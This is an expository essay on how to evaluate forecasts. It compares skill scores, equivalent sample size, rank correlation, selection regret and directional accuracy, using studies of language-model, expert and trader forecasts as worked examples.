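Errors from different sets of targets become comparable once each is expressed relative to a simple forecast of the same targets. A common form is the skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecaster) / (error of the baseline)

With MSE as the error and the targets' mean as the baseline, this is R-squared.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a version for absolute error, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

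MASE = (MAE of the forecasts) / (MAE of the naive forecast on past data)

The naive forecast for a time series repeats the latest observation. A mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of 2 means that the forecasts miss by about twice as much, on average, as one-step-ahead naive forecasts did on the past data. Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE to replace percentage errors, which become infinite when an outcome is zero. They left out two popular alternatives, rankings of methods and the share of cases in which a method beats a benchmark, because neither shows how large the errors are.

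A set of experiments has no latest observation to repeat as a baseline, so the analyst can instead divide a forecast's MAE by the MAE of a constant forecast. For the eight campaigns, this ratio is 0.5 for D, 1.1 for C and 3.4 for B.

In support of Hyndman and Koehler's proposal, *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) showed that MASE also suits the standard statistical test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate. But MASE is still an absolute error, so it rewards forecasting the median, as MAE does. Averaging the ratios also needs care. A forecaster who halves the baseline's error on one set of targets and doubles it on another has an average ratio of 1.25, which looks worse than the baseline, although the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1. If the targets in one set hardly vary, the baseline's error there is tiny and the ratio can be huge.

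Leaving errors unscaled can also let a few series determine the overall score. *Forecasting and loss functions* attributes good MSE results in a well-known competition with 1,001 time series to performance on a small number of them.

The usefulness of a skill score depends on its baseline. For targets that are not time series, *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) recommends starting with the base rate, the typical value in similar cases. Simple baselines can be hard to beat. The same work cites a 1984 test on the yearly sales of 98 consumer products, in which assuming no change was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticizes papers at leading machine-learning conferences, some of them prize winners, for comparing long-term forecasts of seasonal data with weak baselines that ignore the seasons.

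The baseline should also match the measure, so forecasts scored by MAE should be compared with the median. With skewed targets, a forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases can get a lower MAE than the mean by always giving the median.

### Equivalent sample size

A constant is the least informed baseline anyone would use. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, compare a language model with a statistical model that learns from data, and ask how much data the statistical model needs to catch up. If e(N) is the expected error of the statistical model after training on N cases, the equivalent sample size is

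N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ the language model's error

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US household survey. The survey organization released this wave in October 2024, after the model's training data ended. They described each respondent's age, education, work, family and other characteristics, and asked the model to predict one further fact. For comparison, they trained regressions penalized for complexity and random forests, which average many decision trees, on samples of the survey. The last two columns give the lower bounds of 95% confidence intervals for N*.

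| Outcome | GPT-4's error | N* against regression | N* against random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | at least 676 | at least 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 59 | at least 41 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (root-mean-square) | at least 20 | at least 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

GPT-4's error rates for home ownership and smoking are almost the same. A model must be trained on hundreds of respondents to match GPT-4 on home ownership, but there is no evidence that it needs more than one to match it on smoking. A model trained on one person can only give everybody the same answer. The likely explanation is that most respondents don't smoke, so the same answer is right for most of them.

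N* depends on the statistical model used for comparison. A poorly chosen model learns slowly, which makes the language model look valuable, and one that is too rigid may never match the language model, making N* infinite. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend using models well suited to the task.

They also propose a version for treatment effects but have not yet applied it to a trial. Nobody can observe the effect on a single person, because each person either receives the treatment or does not. But in a trial that assigns half the participants to treatment at random, the analyst can replace each treated person's outcome Y with 2Y and each control's with −2Y. Among people with the same characteristics, these new targets average to the treatment effect. They are very noisy, but the noise adds the same amount to every forecaster's MSE and so leaves N* unchanged. Absolute error lacks this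 property, which is another reason to use squared error when targets are noisy.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* compares language models with several baselines. The researchers collected 2,290 descriptions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o tests from published papers, removed the tests' names, and asked other models to predict the scores on a scale from 0 to 100. They call the collection EVALCAST; an earlier version was called PRECOG.

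To rule out that a model had already seen the results, they also collected 79 scores from 52 newly released papers and made the forecasts before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 with web search had an MAE of 14.1 points and a Pearson correlation of 0.78. Its MAE was 45% lower than the 25.5 points from always forecasting the average of the 79 scores, though an error of 14 points on a 100-point scale sounds poor without that baseline.

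| Targets and forecaster | Forecaster's MAE | Constant's MAE | Reduction | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New papers: GPT-5 with search | 14.1 | 25.5 | 45% | 0.78 |
| 2025 papers: GPT-5 | 14.8 | 23.0 | 36% | 0.62 |
| 2025 papers: nearest neighbours | 21.2 | 23.0 | 8% | 0.22 |
| 140 scores: seven PhD students | 19.6 | 21.7 | 10% | 0.40 |

The nearest-neighbour method predicts a score from the scores of tests with similar descriptions. It only slightly outperformed the constant, which suggests that GPT-5 was doing more than matching descriptions. On the same 140 scores, GPT-5 had a lower error than the students, who specialized in language processing and machine learning. Seven people are too few for a general comparison with human experts.

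These comparisons use the mean of the test set as the constant, which makes them slightly strict, though the median would have been at least as hard to beat on MAE.

Some of the other results lack a baseline. On the 23 new scores for which GPT-5 reported more than 50% confidence, its MAE was only 9.3, but those scores may have been closer together. In the 2025 papers, GPT-5 had a larger error for safety tests than for knowledge tests (15.8 against 14.5) but also a higher correlation (0.74 against 0.68). A wider spread of safety scores would explain both differences. Dividing each error by the error of a constant forecast for the same type of test would show whether this explanation is right.

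### The difficulty of exam questions

Benchmark scores are well spread out. Question difficulty in a medical licensing exam is a harder case, because most candidates answer most questions correctly. Yaneva, North and colleagues (2024), in *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty*, describe a competition to predict difficulty from a question's text. The organizers released 466 retired questions with their difficulties for training and kept 201 for testing. They measured difficulty by the share of candidates who answered correctly, rescaled so that harder questions have higher values.

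The winning system predicted question difficulty with a root-mean-square error of 0.299, against 0.311 for a constant baseline, which came 16th, ahead of more than half of the submissions. Yaneva and colleagues suggest that difficulty varied little because the candidates were too similar, all of them able and highly motivated medical students. When the teams predicted response times for the same questions, the best system's error was 23.9 seconds against 31.7 for a constant, a reduction of 24%. The systems therefore found usable information in the questions about response time but very little about difficulty.

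Two years later, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) used the same 201 questions. As judges, language models rated each question's difficulty and picked the harder of two questions. As examinees, they answered the questions, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. A regression trained on the 466 questions then turned these signals into difficulty forecasts.

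| Forecaster | Root-mean-square error | Reduction from the constant | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner in 2024 | 0.299 | 4% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Length and other surface features | 0.299 | 4% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| With comparisons and answers added | 0.280 | 10% | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The second row shows why one baseline may not be enough. Simple features alone, such as question length and whether there was an image, matched the winner of 2024. The language models' comparisons and answers reduced the error by a further 6%.

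Claude Opus 5 reached a Spearman correlation of 0.443 by rating each question once on a scale from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues report no error for these ratings. Calculating one would require converting the ratings from percentiles to the exam's own scale.

### When the ratio is close to 1

One objection is that the exam forecasts could be useful even though they reduced error by only 10%, because a Spearman correlation of 0.45 could help someone put together an exam with both easy and hard questions. In Xiong and colleagues' comparisons, the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, picked the harder of two questions 64% of the time, and more than 80% of the time when the two were furthest apart in difficulty.

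The ratio of a model's MAE to the constant's can be above 1 even when the model has some real ability to put outcomes in order. On the benchmark scores from 2023 and 2024, the language model Qwen2.5-32B had an MAE of 23.5, 10% worse than the constant's 21.4, but its forecasts had a correlation of 0.40 with the actual scores. In pairs of closely matched tests, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B differed by nearly 20 percentage points in how often they put the scores in the right order, although their MAEs differed by only 4 or 5 points.

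A defender of error measures can answer part of this criticism. Root-mean-square error understates the improvement for a user who compares forecasts with costs, because that user's average loss depends on squared error. The 2026 exam system's mean squared error (MSE) is 19% lower than the constant's, while the 2024 winner's is 8% lower. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts would mislead anyone who took them at face value. The decomposition of MSE implies that rescaling them using past scores would reduce the error.

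Another way to judge a reduction in error is by equivalent sample size, the amount of data another method would need to achieve the same reduction. Even a small reduction can be equivalent to a lot of data if the other method improves slowly with more data. Yaneva and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ha and others, which used 12,038 questions from the same family of exams. Its best model used features of the text and had an error only 5% below the constant's. Xiong and colleagues achieved twice that reduction with 466 training questions and the language models' signals. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, but it suggests that text features alone would need many thousands of questions to match those signals.

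Neither answer helps a user much if they only have to pick the harder of two questions or the best of eight campaigns, because the overall level of the forecasts doesn't affect that choice.

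## The case for correlation and rank order

When a health department has to pick the best of eight equally expensive campaigns, only the order of the forecasts matters. People who prefer correlation to error argue that many forecasts of experiments inform choices like this. DellaVigna and Pope (2016) make this argument in *Predicting Experimental Results*, using the example of policymakers and businesspeople who may only want to know which treatment works best or which ones to drop.

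The argument applies when the number of options to pick is fixed. If the department could choose to run no campaign, or if the campaigns had different costs, it would also need to know the level.

### What a correlation is worth to someone choosing

Suppose the department picks the options with the highest forecasts from a longer list. Write u = (f − f̄)/s_f for a forecast's distance from the average forecast, in standard deviations. If forecasts and targets are jointly normal, the expected target for an option with forecast f is

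t̄ + r × s_t × u

Averaging this over the options picked gives the expected gain over picking at random:

gain = i × r × s_t

where i is the average of u among the picked options. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict the offspring of their best animals, and they call i the selection intensity. It depends only on how many options there are and how many of them the department picks. With 16 options, the three highest values of u are on average 1.77, 1.28 and 0.99, so i is 1.35.

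The eight campaigns had a mean effect of 3 points and a standard deviation of 1.14. If a department had 16 campaigns with the same mean and spread and picked three using forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, the average effect of the chosen campaigns would be 3.77 points, a gain of 1.35 × 0.5 × 1.14 = 0.77 points. The next table gives the gain for other choices.

| Choice | i | Gain at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 1 |
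|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Best of 8 | 1.42 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Top 3 of 16 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 2.86 |

The gain is proportional to the correlation r, so forecasts with r = 0.3 provide 30% of the gain from perfect forecasts, even though they reduce the root-mean-square error by at most 5%. A department that rejected the forecaster because 5% looked negligible would give up almost half a percentage point on each of its three campaigns.

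The gain is also proportional to the spread of the targets, so the case is weaker when targets cluster tightly. If the standard deviation were 0.2 points instead of 1.14, the same forecaster with r = 0.5 would add only 0.13 points. The value of that gain depends on the size of the programme. Among 700,000 people, about as many as in the flu-shot trial, it would mean roughly 900 more vaccinations at no extra cost.

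An analyst can estimate the gain even from noisy trials. Measurement noise lowers the correlation and widens the spread of the measured effects by the same factor, so their product, r × s_t, stays the same as long as the noise is unrelated to the forecasts. The estimate will be imprecise if there are few trials.

### Experts, students and online workers

DellaVigna and Pope's study is a good test because its forecasters' skill looks very different when measured by error than by rank order. In the experiment, 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for 10 minutes, earning a point for each pair of presses. The 18 treatments differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. For example, some workers received a payment per 100 points, while others earned money for the Red Cross, had a small chance of a larger payment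 or learned that many earlier participants had scored over 2,000.

DellaVigna and Pope showed the forecasters the average scores in three of the treatments: 1,521 points without an incentive, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points and 2,175 with 10 cents. The forecasters then predicted the averages in the other 15. The actual averages in those 15 ranged from 1,602 to 2,188, with a mean of 1,941 and a standard deviation of 161, or 8% of the mean. Each had a standard error of 23 to 32 points, so most of the spread reflected real differences between treatments.

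The 208 experts were mainly behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists. The other forecasters were economics PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and online workers who had not taken part in the experiment. In the next table, the individual columns give the average individual score in each group, and the group columns give the score of the group's average forecast. The last row gives the scores for a constant forecast of 1,908, the mean of the three results that every forecaster saw.

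| Forecasters | Individual MAE | Individual Spearman | Group MAE | Group Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 experts | 169 | 0.42 | 93 | 0.83 |
| 147 PhD students | 171 | 0.48 | 92 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 0.45 | 88 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 0.37 | 101 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 0.42 | 147 | 0.95 |
| Constant of 1,908 | 129 | undefined | 129 | undefined |

Individual experts had much smaller errors than individual online workers but were no better at ordering the treatments. After adjusting for treatment and question order, DellaVigna and Pope found a difference in absolute error of 102 points. The difference in rank correlation was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.025. Undergraduates and MBA students also had significantly larger errors than the experts, but their rank correlations did not differ significantly from the experts'.

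The experts had lower error in other comparisons, but the undergraduates' average forecast had a slightly lower MAE than the experts' average.

The typical expert's forecasts had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the outcomes, even though the constant forecast beats the typical individual in every group on MAE. According to the selection formula, using forecasts with that correlation to pick the top three of 15 treatments would gain about 95 points over picking at random. A policymaker who judged forecasts by error alone would miss this gain, because they would choose the constant forecast, which predicts the same result for every treatment and so cannot rank them.

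Averaging forecasts improves both measures. Averaging five experts' forecasts lowers the MAE from 169 to 114, below the constant forecast's MAE, and raises the Spearman correlation from 0.42 to 0.65. The average forecast of all 208 experts did better than 96% of the individual experts.

The online workers' average forecast put the 15 treatments in almost perfect order, but its squared error was only slightly smaller than a constant forecast's. Its MSE was 23,660, against 26,057 for always forecasting the targets' mean, which gives an R-squared of 0.09. Its Pearson correlation was 0.95, which is 0.90 when squared. The penalties for wrong level and spread in Murphy's formula account for the whole difference between 0.90 and 0.09.

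### An error in level

DellaVigna and Pope attribute the online workers' large errors to low forecasts. A quarter of these workers predicted an average across the 15 treatments that was at least 200 points too low, while hardly any experts did. The group's average forecast is consistent with this. Its root-mean-square error of 154 is only slightly higher than its MAE of 147, so its errors were similar in size on most treatments, as they would be if every forecast were too low by the same amount.

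Averaging 762 people's forecasts made the order so good because it removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it leaves in any mistake that most of them share. The experts also shared a mistake, about a treatment that paid only 1 cent per 1,000 points. On average they expected it to have the lowest score of all 15 treatments, at 1,657, perhaps because of a well-known argument that a very small payment can be worse than none. Workers scored 1,883, higher than in four other treatments.

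That mistake lowered the experts' correlation but would not have hurt someone looking for the most effective treatments. The three treatments with the experts' highest average forecasts had a mean score of 2,158, compared with 2,160 for the three best treatments.

Some apparent signs of forecasting skill also turned out to reflect how high the forecasts were overall. DellaVigna and Pope asked the forecasters how many of their 15 predictions would be within 100 points of the truth. Online workers who expected five more correct predictions had a mean absolute error about 44 points lower, but they were no better at ordering the treatments. More confident forecasters gave higher numbers, which in this experiment were closer to the truth.

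Accuracy on a single treatment, which paid 4 cents per 100 points, gave a similar result. An online worker who was 100 points closer on that treatment was about 31 points closer on the others, but had a rank correlation only 0.02 higher. DellaVigna and Pope used this kind of information to find the most promising fifth of online workers, whose individual errors nearly matched the experts'. Such screening would help a research team that needs the size of an effect much more than one that only wants a ranking, since the unscreened workers already ranked the treatments as well as the experts did.

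DellaVigna and Pope added rank correlation to their measures at the suggestion of seminar audiences, and especially of Katy Milkman, who co-wrote the guide to megastudies. Their preregistration, a public plan filed in advance, had named only absolute error, squared error and the number of forecasts within 100 points. None of the forecasters had a direct incentive to get the order right. Five randomly chosen experts, students or MBA students would each receive $1,000 minus 1/200 of their mean squared error.

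A measure that researchers add later deserves more suspicion than a planned one, because they may try several and keep the most interesting result. That risk seems small here, because DellaVigna and Pope kept their planned measures in the paper, and the Pearson correlation also showed no significant difference between experts and non-experts. The small number of treatments is a more serious limit. The standard errors reflect the hundreds of forecasters, but all of them predicted the same 15 outcomes. With other treatments, the experts might not share a mistake as large as the one about very low pay, and their average forecast might then rank the treatments more accurately than the online workers' average.

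### GPT-4's oversized effects

Language models can also order effects well but get their sizes wrong, as GPT-4 did when predicting 469 effects in 70 survey experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026) used preregistered experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants in total. Ashokkumar and colleagues obtained each predicted effect by comparing GPT-4's simulated answers between conditions.

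In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report r = 0.85 over 476 effects. For studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data because they were unpublished, r was 0.90, which is evidence against the model having memorized the results. They describe GPT-4 in this version as equalling or surpassing human forecasters. In the *Nature* version, they claim only that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts, and they also report high correlations for openly available models.

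A correlation of 0.85 would make GPT-4 extremely useful for selection if it applied to the options within a single experiment. Selecting from 16 options using its forecasts would then achieve 85% of the gain from perfect forecasts. But the correlation was calculated on effects pooled from many experiments. Pooling can raise a correlation, and so can the choice of which condition to subtract from which.

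The second archive in the *Nature* study is closer to the problem of choosing between interventions. It contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large trials that test many interventions for the same goal at once. The correlations were lower than in the first archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. They may be lower because the interventions in a megastudy differ little compared with the noise in measuring them. Even a modest correlation could be useful because, as the economist Steve Bickley noted when the study came out, experiments take considerable time and money. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested selecting interventions as one of several practical uses.

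### Repairing the scale

A defender of correlation can argue that users can correct GPT-4's exaggeration afterwards. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and the right average, but twice the spread. Their R-squared is 2 × 0.85 × 2 − 2² = −0.6. Multiplying each prediction's distance from the average by 0.85/2 = 0.425 raises it to 0.72. Someone who only wants to pick the best intervention can skip this step, because it doesn't change how the predictions rank.

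The repair requires earlier experiments for which the analyst has both predictions and results. The analyst fits a line that predicts the results from the predictions and applies it to new cases. With n earlier cases, the line's slope and level are only estimates, and the resulting error lowers the R-squared that one can expect on new cases to about

1 − (1 − r²) × (n + 1)(n − 2) / [n(n − 3)]

This assumes independent, normally distributed cases. The next table compares a strong correlation with a weaker one.

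| Earlier cases | Expected R-squared at r = 0.85 | Expected R-squared at r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 0.72 | 0.16 |

When forecasts correlate strongly with outcomes, correcting them using 10 earlier cases recovers most of the possible accuracy. At a correlation of 0.4, forecasts corrected with 10 cases are no more accurate than always predicting the targets' mean, and 20 cases recover less than half of the possible accuracy. Effects from the same experiment are not independent, so 20 effects from two experiments would improve the correction less than 20 from separate experiments.

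The earlier cases also have to resemble the new ones. The right multiplier, r/k, is smaller where the correlation is lower. If an analyst estimated the multiplier from survey experiments and applied it to a megastudy with a lower correlation, the adjusted forecasts would still be too spread out, unless the original forecasts were also less exaggerated in the megastudy.

A single multiplier cannot correct an exaggeration that differs between types of intervention. If a model tripled the effects of persuasive essays but predicted the effects of reminders accurately, it would often rank a weak essay above a strong reminder, and dividing every forecast by the same number would not change that ranking. The analyst would need a separate correction for each type, which would require more data. This error lowers the correlation when a comparison includes both types, but it would not be detectable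 from a high correlation among essays alone.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers who automate AI research have this kind of selection problem, because language models can propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether a language model can predict which proposals are worth running. Asking Claude Opus 5 to score 16 proposals cost about $6.30. Running one typical experiment from their collection took 42 hours on an H100 chip and cost about $127.

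The collection has 2,653 records from nine research settings. Each record describes a change to a system, such as a new way of mixing the training data, and the measured gain over the unchanged system. Claude gave its median estimate of the gain from each proposed change. In one set of tests, it received either no earlier results or 244 records from four settings, then forecast the gains from 71 changes in a fifth. All five settings involved training small language models from scratch. The measure of success was bits per byte, which shows how well a model predicts text; lower is better.

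Wang and colleagues scored the forecasts by MAE and Spearman correlation, and then scored the choices that would follow from them. They divided the test cases into random groups of 16 and picked the three with the highest forecasts from each group. The selection regret is

regret = (best gain in the group) − (best gain among the three picked)

Regret is zero when the picks include the best candidate. With three picks from the eight campaigns, regret is zero for B and D, who order the campaigns correctly, and 2.4 points for C, who reverses them. The constant baseline A doesn't rank the campaigns, so its picks are random and its expected regret is 0.9 points. Regret therefore gives a sensible score to a constant forecast, for which correlation is undefined.

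The next table shows the results with and without records from other settings. MAE and regret are in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Setting | MAE without | MAE with | Spearman without | Spearman with | Regret without | Regret with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 11.1 | 9.28 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 4.27 | 2.24 |
| OLMo3-190M | 7.94 | 8.56 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 | 9.20 | 7.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
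| Marin | 9.35 | 8.18 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Nanochat | 27.9 | 27.0 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 4.94 | 2.22 |

Average regret across the five settings fell by 52%. In a separate set of five tests where Claude received records from the same setting, regret fell by an average of 58%.

On OLMo3-190M, the records raised the MAE by 8%, from 0.00794 to 0.00856, but they also raised the Spearman correlation from 0.72 to 0.78 and cut regret by two thirds. A team that looked only at MAE would have left the records out and made worse choices.

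This pattern fits the case for correlation, but the evidence from OLMo3-190M is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the change in Spearman correlation runs from −0.07 to +0.18, so the records may not have improved the rank order at all. When Wang and colleagues trained the unchanged system three times from different random starting points, its score had a standard deviation of 0.005. That is several times the fall in regret, so chance probably affected which candidate counted as the best. The evidence is stronger in two of the other settings, OLMo3-100M and Nanochat, where the Spearman correlation rose by about 0.15, the intervals exclude zero and regret fell by about half.

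Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer research programme on OLMo3-100M. In each of eight rounds, the forecaster chose three of 16 new proposals to run and received their results. The best gain found by the end was 11.6% higher when the forecaster started with records from the other settings, and 15.8% higher when it started with records from OLMo3-100M itself.

### When a good ranking misses the best options

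Wang and colleagues warn that a good overall ranking does not guarantee finding the few best candidates. In their Marin results, for example, records from other settings improved both the MAE and the Spearman correlation, but regret rose slightly, from 0.00074 to 0.00079. That rise is tiny compared with the noise, so the better scores brought no visible benefit for selection.

The Spearman correlation gives the same weight to the order of the worst options as to the order of the best. For example, three forecasters might each rank 16 options, from which a user will pick three.

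| Forecaster | Spearman correlation | Are the picks the best three? |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the best option fourth, everything else in order | 0.98 | No, they miss the best option |
| Gets the top three right, orders the rest at random | 0.46 on average | Yes |
| Gets the top three right, reverses the rest | −0.07 | Yes |

If the best option is much better than the second-best, the user should prefer either of the last two forecasters to the first. The selection formula does not show this because it assumes forecasts are equally informative throughout the range.

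Such differences occur in practice. Wang and colleagues compared Claude with a nearest-neighbour method in a setting about making a language model produce text faster. With records from the same setting, Claude had an MAE of 1.3 tokens per second against 13.2 for the nearest-neighbour method, and a Spearman correlation of 0.88 against 0.62. Yet Claude's regret was higher, at 2.5 tokens per second against 1.6. This is probably because any change that degraded the text too much counted as a speed of zero. Recognizing those failures greatly improves MAE and the overall ranking, but helps little in telling the fastest good configuration from the next fastest.

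If correlation is the right measure for people who have to choose, it should at least predict regret better than MAE does. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Their ten tests, five with records from the same setting and five with records from other settings, each compare four forecasters: Claude without records, Claude with records, the nearest-neighbour method and a regression. Across the ten tests, that makes 60 pairs of forecasters. The forecaster with the lower MAE had the lower regret in 51 pairs. The one with the higher Spearman correlation had the lower regret in 48, and one pair was tied on correlation.

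MAE and Spearman correlation favoured different forecasters in only six of the 60 pairs. MAE favoured the better selector in four of them and Spearman correlation in two. These results do not support the claim that rank correlation is the better guide for selection, at least when the forecasters have no large error in level. They do not show that MAE is better either, because the pairs overlap and some differences are very small. DellaVigna and Pope's online workers did have a large error in level, and MAE would have led a user to discard their forecasts even though they put the treatments in nearly perfect order.

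Regret directly measures the loss for someone who knows how many options they will pick. However, it depends on only two outcomes in each group of 16, the best available and the best picked, while a correlation uses all 16. Wang and colleagues averaged regret over 200 random divisions of the test cases, but a set of 71 changes fills only four groups of 16 at a time. Reshuffling them reduces the effect of an unlucky division without adding experiments, so a single exceptional change can influence the result in all 200 divisions.

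## The case for direction and statistical significance

A health department with only one campaign to consider can't use a ranking. It needs to know whether the campaign's effect will be worth the cost of running it. Many other decisions are also choices between two options. An investor buys or sells, a regulator approves or refuses a treatment, and a research team runs or drops a study. On this view, a forecast is good if it leads to the right choice, and its error matters only when it changes that choice.

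Directional accuracy fits such decisions well when the reference value is the point where the decision changes. In the earlier example, a campaign was worth running only if its effect was above 3.8 points. Measured from 3.8, D got the direction right for seven of the eight campaigns, A and C for six, and B for three. The forecasters rank in the same order by the department's losses, which were 0.2 points with D, 1.4 with A and C, and 5.0 with B. Measured from zero, all four forecasters scored 100%.

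### What a trader earns from a forecast

Evidence for direction comes from finance, where trading profits measure what a forecast was worth. In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why firms pay for professional forecasts when conventional error measures often show that a naive model forecasts about as well. They compared these error measures with the profits from using the forecasts and found only very weak relationships.

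Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, summarize the results for interest rates on US Treasury bills. Root-mean-square error was not significantly correlated with profit, and the correlation was often positive, meaning that larger errors went with larger profits. Directional accuracy, however, was significantly correlated with profit.

The reason is easy to see for a trader who always holds a single contract. If the price moves the way the trader bet, the trader gains the size of the move, and otherwise loses it. The size of the forecast has no effect on the result. If d is the share of days with the right direction, and being right has nothing to do with the size of the move, then

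expected profit = (2d − 1) × (sum of all daily moves, ignoring sign) − trading costs

Dorfman and McIntosh simulated this kind of trading with the 1988 prices of corn and soybean futures (contracts to buy or sell a crop at a later date). They generated artificial forecasts with a chosen directional accuracy, scattered the correct ones at random over 250 trading days, and repeated this 5,000 times for each level of accuracy. Closing one position and opening another cost $50. The table shows what the forecasts were worth, for one contract over one year, to a trader only very slightly averse to risk.

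| Directional accuracy | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | $6,421 |
| 60% | $2,503 | $18,775 |
| 70% | $11,061 | $44,474 |
| 80% | $19,693 | $69,350 |
| 100% | $36,975 | $120,361 |

The values follow the formula closely. At 50% accuracy, the trader changes position on about half of the days. At $50 each, 125 changes cost $6,250, which is almost exactly the loss in both markets. Each additional 5 percentage points of accuracy adds about $4,300 for corn and $12,700 for soybeans, whose contracts moved more.

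A forecast can predict direction well enough to be valuable to a trader while barely reducing error. If forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed around zero with correlation r, the chance of getting the sign right is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, the same as the chance of ordering a random pair correctly. A directional accuracy of 55% then corresponds to a correlation of 0.16 and an R-squared of at most 0.024. Root-mean-square error falls by only about 1%, but the soybean trader earns $6,421. Near 50% accuracy, R-squared grows with the square of the accuracy above 50%. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* (2026) examines this relation for financial forecasts, where complex models often have an R-squared close to zero but still predict direction.

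The simulation assumes that forecasts are equally likely to be correct on large and small moves, which may not be true of real forecasts. A trader who is right on nine days when the price moves by $100 and wrong on a tenth when it moves by $1,000 has a directional accuracy of 90% and a loss of $100. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* therefore recommends a loss function that accounts for both the size and the sign of the actual move.

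*Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015), a later study of 45 currency pairs, reports that profit was more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the errors. It also shows that predicting the right direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. For example, a currency can rise as forecast, but by less than the interest the trader gave up to hold it.

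### When one answer is usually right

Prices go up about as often as they go down, so 50% accuracy is a sensible standard for a trader who forecasts direction. Treatment effects are more often positive, because researchers test interventions that they expect to work. Suppose effects are normally distributed with an average of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1 point. Someone who always forecasts "positive" is then right about 84% of the time.

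This high base rate also makes differences between forecasters harder to see. The next table gives the directional accuracy of forecasts whose level and spread are the best for their correlation.

| Correlation r | Effects average 0 | Effects average 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 84.5% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 92% |

A correlation of 0.5 gives half of the possible gain when choosing the best campaigns, but here it adds less than half a percentage point of directional accuracy. Well-scaled forecasts with that correlation are negative in only about 2% of cases, and in those cases the predicted sign is not much more likely to be right than a coin toss. Bao and colleagues reported a 96% match for 590 effects, so it is hard to judge that result without knowing how many of the effects were positive.

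A single percentage also does not show which cases the forecaster gets wrong. Someone who always forecasts "positive" is right about every helpful intervention and wrong about every harmful one.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published the standard correction in 1992. Write p_t for the share of targets that are positive, and p_f for the share of forecasts that are positive. If forecasts and targets had nothing to do with each other, the share with the same sign would be

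P* = p_t × p_f + (1 − p_t) × (1 − p_f)

With 84% positive targets and 90% positive forecasts, this is 0.756 + 0.016, or about 77%. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time is then only 3 percentage points better than chance. To test whether such a difference could be luck, Pesaran and Timmermann divided it by its standard error. With many cases n and an observed accuracy P, the test statistic is approximately

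S = (P − P*) / [2 √( p_t(1 − p_t) × p_f(1 − p_f) / n )]

For 100 cases, S is 1.3, which is too small to rule out luck. At the same accuracy, S would reach 1.96 with about 240 cases.

The Economics Network, a teaching resource for university economists, gives an example in which a direction test and squared error rank two forecasts in opposite order. The first forecast has a mean squared error of 11 and a test statistic of 0.75. The second has a mean squared error of nearly 45,000 and a statistic of 10.05, so only the second predicts direction better than chance.

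The statistic S is √n times the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables, the sign of the forecast and the sign of the target. It therefore shares the limits of correlation. A forecaster who always answers "positive" has no score, because p_f, the share of positive forecasts, is 1 and the formula becomes zero over zero. A forecaster can also beat chance and still be right less often than one who always answers "positive".

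| | Actually positive | Actually negative |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast positive | 77 | 13 |
| Forecast negative | 7 | 3 |

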